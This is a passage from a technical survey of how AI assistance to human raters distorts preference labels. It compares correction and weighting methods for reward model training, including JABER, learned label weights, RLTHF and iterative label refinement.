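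Giving more weight to better judges doesn't solve this. Kohli tried established methods for doing so, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the AI panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the right answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. On a set of preference comparisons, the nine models were only as informative as two independent judges.

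A developer can do more by limiting who gets help. Suppose three of five raters share an adviser and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, while the other two work alone and make independent errors. The average correlation across all ten pairs of raters is then 0.15, and the panel is equivalent to about 3.1 independent raters, compared with 1.7 if all five shared the adviser.

To estimate r, the developer needs items with known answers, such as pairs in which one answer gives a dangerous dose. Agreement alone isn't enough, because good raters agree whenever the right choice is obvious. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how this can distort estimates of how much repeated judgments by AI models depend on one another. When it pooled correct and incorrect items, the more accurate models' judgments appeared far more correlated than those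 of the other models, but the difference disappeared when it measured the two groups separately.

The formula matters most when many people judge the same pair. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation between judgments of the same prompt barely reduced precision on Arena, where users compare chatbots, because people there rarely judge the same prompt. This finding does not rule out bias from a shared adviser. If judges consult the same chatbot and it favours long answers on every prompt, it pushes labels toward long answers across the whole dataset, and a check for correlation within each prompt will not detect this.

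### Tracking correctness and shared bias together

When two raters agree on a label, a developer may have to decide whether both are right or both have been misled. Yang, Liwang and colleagues published a method for this in *JABER* (November 2026). For each label, it keeps a joint estimate of whether the label is right and whether a shared bias affected it. It then chooses the cheapest sensible step, which may be to accept the label, ask another reviewer to check it, get a new label, send it to a final arbitrator or leave it unresolved.

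In JABER's motivating example, a rater prefers the longer of two answers and two reviewers approve the choice. The label may be right, or the reviewers may share a bias towards length. Suppose the label starts with a 70% chance of being right, there is a 30% chance that the bias is active, and biased reviewers approve wrong labels as often as unbiased reviewers approve right ones. As approvals accumulate, a method that treats them as independent will put the probability that the label is right close to 100%. Under JABER's formula, the probability levels off at about 84% however many more such reviewers approve it, and only a different kind of evidence can move it further.

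In simulations, JABER's total loss, which combines the cost of checks with penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, was on average 4.65% lower than that of a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. When errors carried high penalties, JABER's loss was 10.05% lower than that of a version that planned only one step ahead.

Yang and colleagues also tested JABER on 40 factual claims, using AI models as reviewers that shared some misleading background information. One claim wrongly denied that *The Hobbit* came out on September 21, 1937, and the background gave the date as September 22. Two reviewers accepted the false claim. JABER estimated a 75.6% chance that they were right but also flagged a possible shared bias, so it called in an arbitrator who had not seen the background, and the arbitrator restored the correct label. JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, while a version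 that ignored shared bias made one. The test was small, and a fixed order of checks that used the same joint estimate did equally well.

JABER's main weakness is that its users must specify how reliable each kind of reviewer is and how strongly each bias affects them. The theory and main simulations assume these numbers are known, and the researchers estimated them for the 40 claims from only 16 others. In a test on health questions, they estimated that replacement labels would be right 72.7% of the time, but the true figure was 80%. JABER therefore left every question unresolved, although replacing the labels would have cost less at low prices. It also did worse than simpler methods under some other penalties.

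Modelling cannot always make repeated checks informative. On difficult pairs from LLMBar, a test of how well AI judges match human preferences, further judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so agreement was almost worthless as evidence. With a log of which adviser each human rater used, a developer could at least see when raters shared a source, without having to infer it from their votes.

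### What each method treats as true

These methods answer different questions, because each one compares labels with a different standard.

| Method | What it treats as the truth |
|---|---|
| Suggestion term | What raters would choose without the suggestion |
| CleverLabel | The spread of choices among unaided people |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average of whatever labels the developer trusts |
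| Effective number of raters | A known right answer to each item |
| JABER | One right answer out of two |

The suggestion term and CleverLabel suit the wedding toast because they are meant to recover the rater's own preference. JABER does not suit it, since neither toast is a wrong answer. For the tax return, JABER is suitable and the other two are not. If help raises the share of raters who pick the correct total from 40% to 58%, correcting it back to 40% makes the labels worse.

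Suppose that, for the ibuprofen question, a tool tells raters about the kidney risk and also recommends answer B. Some raters switch because of the fact and others because of the recommendation, so subtracting a single suggestion term would remove both effects. The developer could instead randomly give some raters the fact alone and others the fact with the recommendation, estimate separate terms for the fact and the recommendation, and subtract only the latter. Prediction-powered inference can also estimate informed preference if the 500 trusted labels come from people who saw the fact but not the recommendation.

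### False declarations

All corrections that rely on unassisted labels become inaccurate if some of those raters secretly had help. Suppose 70% of assisted raters and 50% of unassisted raters choose answer B, a true difference of 20 points. If 30% of the labels marked "unassisted" were actually assisted, 56% of that group will favour B (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70%). The measured difference will be only 14 points, so the developer will underestimate the influence of help.

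Errors in the other direction shrink the difference further. If 10% of the labels marked "assisted" had no help, perhaps because raters ticked the wrong box, it falls to 12 points. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. A developer who knew those rates could recover the 20 points by dividing the measured difference by the same number, as long as hidden help influences raters as much as declared help and the errors are unrelated to which answer raters chose. Neither assumption is safe, because raters who hide their help may well copy more of it.

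The same 30% would distort the other estimates. The suggestion term in the earlier example would be 0.51 instead of 0.73. In the comparison of models A and B, the supposedly unassisted share would be 57.4% instead of 55%, and the corrected estimate would be 56.4% instead of 54%. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, and the margin of error would not account for it, because prediction-powered inference treats the trusted labels as correct.

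Careful supervision is therefore most useful for the small trusted sample. In that example, 500 unassisted labels were enough to correct 10,000 assisted ones. A developer could supervise a random selection of its raters while they label those 500 pairs, and let raters use AI help on the rest if they disclose it.

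## Training reward models on separated labels

A developer that has recorded which labels were made with AI assistance still has to decide how to use the two kinds to train a reward model. It can drop one kind, weight the two differently, include each label's kind in the reward model's input, train a separate reward model on each kind, or keep the unassisted labels for testing only.

The choice can change which answer wins. Suppose equal numbers of raters judge pairs like the ibuprofen one with and without AI help. The short answer gets 55% of the unassisted labels but only 30% of the assisted ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model would learn the following:

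| Labels used for training | Weighted share for the short answer | Answer in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted only | 55% | Short, by 0.20 |
| Both, with each unassisted label counted four times | 50% | Neither |
| Both, counted equally | 42.5% | Long, by 0.30 |
| Assisted only | 30% | Long, by 0.85 |

### Dropping, marking or splitting the labels

Dropping the assisted labels is the simplest option, and it suits tasks like the wedding toast. The harm depends on which pairs are dropped. If raters mostly ask for help with hard pairs, mostly easy ones will remain. That may do little harm, because *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026) found that training on easier pairs, where one answer was much better than the other, consistently gave better results, especially with small models. But a pair can also be hard because the rater doesn't know the subject, such as an unfamiliar drug,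 and a reward model trained without any labels on such questions will be unreliable on them.

A developer can instead keep every label and add its source to the reward model's input, for example by putting the word "assisted" before the question. Later, the developer can change this word to "unassisted" to estimate what people would choose alone. Unlike a single suggestion term, this lets the effect of help differ between drug questions and toasts. The added word has to change how the reward model scores an answer's features, because adding the same amount to both answers' scores cancels out. The developer also needs both kinds of label on each type of question, since the reward model cannot learn what unassisted raters prefer on drug questions from assisted labels alone.

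Training a separate reward model on each kind of label lets the developer look for pairs on which assisted and unassisted raters would probably disagree. The developer should compare which response each model scores higher, not the raw scores, because the two models' scores have no common scale. Some disagreements will be noise, since each model is trained on only part of the data.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on their human-verified labels to approximate "true" human preferences, and used it to filter public data. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either a group of AI judges or their best other reward model. This kept about five million pairs without any new labelling. But they had let their annotators use chatbots, so the reward model can't be used to tell what the annotators would have preferred without that help.

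Another option is to train one reward model on both kinds of labels, choosing the kind by subject. Yuntao Bai and colleagues did something similar in 2022, according to Zhong and colleagues, with AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. A developer could use AI-assisted labels for tax returns and unassisted ones for toasts. But if the reward model favoured longer answers on tax questions, the developer could not tell whether the subject or the AI assistance caused it.

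Keeping unassisted labels only for testing requires fewer of them than the other options. With 500 labels, the margin of error on a reward model's accuracy is about four percentage points. Such a test can expose problems that don't show up in the reward model's own scores, like the worsening answers in Wu's experiment with swapped labels.

The test becomes less useful if the developer keeps basing decisions on it. Liu and colleagues used their human-verified labels to pick the best version of the reward model, find its weak spots and give AI judges examples. They kept a separate human-labelled set for checks that did not affect the process. A low score can also be misleading, since a reward model trained on assisted labels may disagree with unassisted raters about a tax return when the model is right and they are wrong.

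### Learning how much each label should count

No published study seems to have trained reward models on assisted and unassisted labels for the same pairs and compared the results. Liu and colleagues came closest by comparing three levels of help, but they used different pairs for each level. The other research on mixed sources combines human labels with labels made by AI models, so it applies most directly to raters who copy a chatbot's verdict and less to those who only look up a fact.

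To weight two kinds of label by hand, a developer has to know how far to trust each. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, show how to learn the weights from a small target set of trusted labels:

1. Give every training label a weight of 1, and train the reward model for a while. Each label's penalty is multiplied by its weight.
2. Measure the loss, which is the average penalty, on the target set.
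3. Calculate for each training label whether counting it slightly more would have raised or lowered that loss.
4. Lower the weights of labels that raise the loss, but never below zero, and increase the weights of labels that reduce it.
5. Continue training with the new weights, and repeat.

The third step traces the effect of each label's weight back through the training calculations, which avoids retraining the model once per label. In several experiments, each update moved a weight by 0.1, so a label that kept raising the loss would have a weight of zero after ten updates.

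The training data came from Arena, a site where users compare pairs of chatbot answers. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judge the same pairs, and it chose the same answer as the user 68% of the time. They trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both sets together. The target set contained 3,000 Arena votes on expert-level prompts, and the test set contained 547 more.

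Without learned weights, the reward model trained only on human labels did best. Adding the Gemini labels made it worse, although the mixture still beat Gemini labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture did best, and the model trained only on Gemini labels came much closer to the one trained only on human labels. Driss and colleagues show the models' losses in a chart but don't give the numbers. The test set is also small, so narrow gaps between the models could be due to chance.

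They do report the losses for a harder test, in which they trained on about 155,000 Arena votes and used science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target. Learned weights cut the loss on new comparisons from 0.6631 to 0.5572. A reward model that gave every answer a 50% chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful about this target. Its loss matches that of a model that always gives the preferred answer a 51.5% chance, compared with 57.3% after weighting.

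The weighted model benefited from thousands of trusted labels that the unweighted one never saw, so Driss and colleagues also tested adding trusted labels to the ordinary training data. With a smaller set of Arena votes, the best approach was to use 250 trusted pairs as the target and train on the rest. This beat training on all the trusted pairs at every budget they tried.

Weighting labels also worked better than dropping them. In a separate comparison on the same science target, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method of discarding unhelpful labels. When three such methods kept only the 10% of labels they rated most useful, their losses ranged from 1.02 to 1.76, much worse than guessing. In the pairs kept by one of these methods, the user had chosen the shorter answer 80.6% of the time, compared with 40.3% across all pairs. A developer who drops assisted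 labels should check for similar side effects, such as a change in the length of the winning answers.

Calculating the weights takes a lot of computation, but developers can reuse them. Driss and colleagues learned the weights with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and they improved models of up to 7 billion. The team also trained a simple formula that predicts a label's weight from the text of the question and answers, so developers can weight new labels without repeating the calculation. *DORM*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, takes a related approach. It bases the starting weights on how uncertain models are about each pair and how much their predictions disagree, then adjusts the weights to improve results on a validation set.

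### Choosing the trusted labels

Driss and colleagues' method does not require a record of where each training label came from. When they mixed in 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results, the weights of those votes fell during training, even though the training data did not mark them as suspect. This is encouraging for a developer who cannot tell which raters secretly used a chatbot. The method still requires trusted labels as its target, which is another reason to supervise a small sample closely.

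However, the method lowers the weight of labels that make the reward model worse at predicting the target, whoever made them, so it will not reliably find hidden AI help. A verdict copied from a chatbot keeps its weight if it fits the target, and an honest rater with unusual taste may lose influence.

Whoever chooses the target set therefore decides which judgments count. In the ibuprofen example, a target set of unassisted labels would favour training labels for the short answer, moving the reward model towards the top row of the table. With target labels from pharmacists working with an AI fact-checker, the same training data would move it towards the bottom row. Both reward models could do very well on new labels of the kind their developer chose to trust.

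Driss and colleagues' two target sets reflect different standards. The expert-level set records what Arena users liked. The science set combines mathematics answers checked for correctness with labels from HelpSteer3, whose raters had relevant qualifications and were not allowed to use chatbots. Neither is a neutral measure of quality. A developer should say who labelled its target set, what help the labellers had and what they were asked to judge, because these choices affect the reward model even if the rest of the data stays the same.

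Training can also overfit a small target set. In one experiment with the expert-level target, the first few updates improved the reward model's predictions of new votes, but later updates made them worse even as the model kept improving on the target set. Driss and colleagues used a separate set of 100 labels to decide when to stop. If all the trusted labels came from twenty raters in a supervised room, the weights could start to reflect those twenty people's habits, so the labels used to decide when to stop should come from other raters.

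Weights can also only reduce a label's influence, not correct the label. Driss and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, choosing the right training examples can remove the effect of a systematic labelling error that would remain after ordinary training on the target set. But in their proof, about half of the examples are free of the error. If AI help tilts every drug label towards long answers, there are no undistorted drug labels to favour, so the developer has to collect some.

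### Sending selected pairs to people

Developers can also decide before labelling which pairs need a person. DeepMind's fact-checking study did this by giving people the items on which the AI was least confident. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to preference labels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The procedure keeps labels that the reward model's scores strongly support and reverses those they strongly contradict. People judge pairs from the uncertain range in between. A new reward model is then trained on the improved data, with each human label counted four times, and the cycle repeats several times.

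On a dataset of about 161,000 chatbot comparisons, this raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs, or roughly 9,700. On 93,000 pairs of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. When the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen pairs, accuracy rose only about a sixteenth as much on the chatbot comparisons and a fifth as much on the summaries.

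Xu and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred these models' answers to those of a model not trained on preference labels.

| Source of the labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
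| "Human" labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The results look excellent, but the researchers had used a reward model to change some of the "human" labels. To remove mistakes, they trained the model on existing human labels and reversed every label that did not match its predictions, which was 25% of the chatbot comparisons and 20% of the summaries. Models trained on the altered labels scored better. The original human labels gave 51.0% and 59.4%, so on summaries GPT-4o's labels were almost as useful.

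The finding that 6–7% is enough therefore applies to labels that a reward model had already cleaned, which are probably easier for another reward model to predict. It is weak evidence about people's own preferences. If most raters like funny wedding toasts, a reward model will tend to flag a vote for a sentimental one as a mistake, and reversing that vote would erase a real difference in taste.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, try to protect such differences. They build on work by Lester Miranda and colleagues (2025) on routing, which means deciding whether a person or an AI should label each pair. A small model predicts what each of many people would choose, and three larger models estimate where it is likely to be wrong. If the small model gives answer A a chance of p and the larger models give it an average chance of m, the estimated error is

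m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

Suppose the small model gives answer A an 80% chance. The estimated error is 0.16 if the larger models also give it 80%, and 0.46 if they give it 30%, so a person's label is more useful in the second case. The method can then give extra priority to people whose preferences the AI predicts poorly, or to a group the developer chooses.

With true labels on 20% of pairs and AI predictions on the rest, the trained models recovered 75–86% of the average improvement from true labels on every pair. They recovered only 40–49% when people were sent the pairs on which the small model was least certain. The "people" in this training data were written profiles with synthetic preferences, so the experiment tests the routing method, not human raters.

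The developer's priorities strongly affected which profiles got accurate labels. In one setting, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the profiles gave that tenth more than a third of the true labels and left the others with less accurate labels on average. But the effect mostly disappeared after training. In two of the datasets, four different sets of priorities changed each measure of the final model's accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points for the profiles used in training. This suggests that choosing whose labels to collect may matter less than expected. The choice between assisted and unassisted targets could matter more, because the two kinds of labels may differ for the same pair.

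Routing also makes hidden AI help more harmful. The selected pairs are hard for models, and raters may also find them hard and turn to a chatbot. If a rater copies the answer of the same model that first labelled the pair, the developer pays for a human judgment but gets the model's label again. Under the weighting that Xu and colleagues used, that label would also count four times.

### Correcting training examples instead

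Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on preference labels. If raters often choose the wrong answer, their comparisons may be more useful for improving those examples than for training the model directly. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied training when both the examples and the comparisons contain many mistakes. The unreliable supervisors were small AI models and, in one experiment, people working under time limits.

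They first tried direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. The method penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. With a weak penalty, the model learned the supervisors' mistakes. A strong penalty limited this, but it also stopped the model from unlearning the mistakes it had picked up from the examples.

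In iterative label refinement, the supervisor instead compares an existing example answer with a new one written by the model. If the supervisor prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one, and the developer retrains the model on the revised examples. A wrong comparison can still put a worse answer into the data, but the model learns from all the examples together and can change much more between rounds. The method worked better than direct preference optimisation on mathematics, database code and safe responses to instructions, and also when the supervisors were people working under time limits.

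For tasks like the tax return, a developer with unreliable raters could therefore ask them to check example answers instead of collecting more preference labels. AI assistance might make this checking unnecessary. When Ye and colleagues used a perfect judge for the mathematics comparisons, direct preference optimisation did improve the model, even though the examples still contained mistakes. Real assistance is not perfect, but ordinary training on assisted raters' labels may work well if they choose the correct tax total much more often than unassisted raters do.
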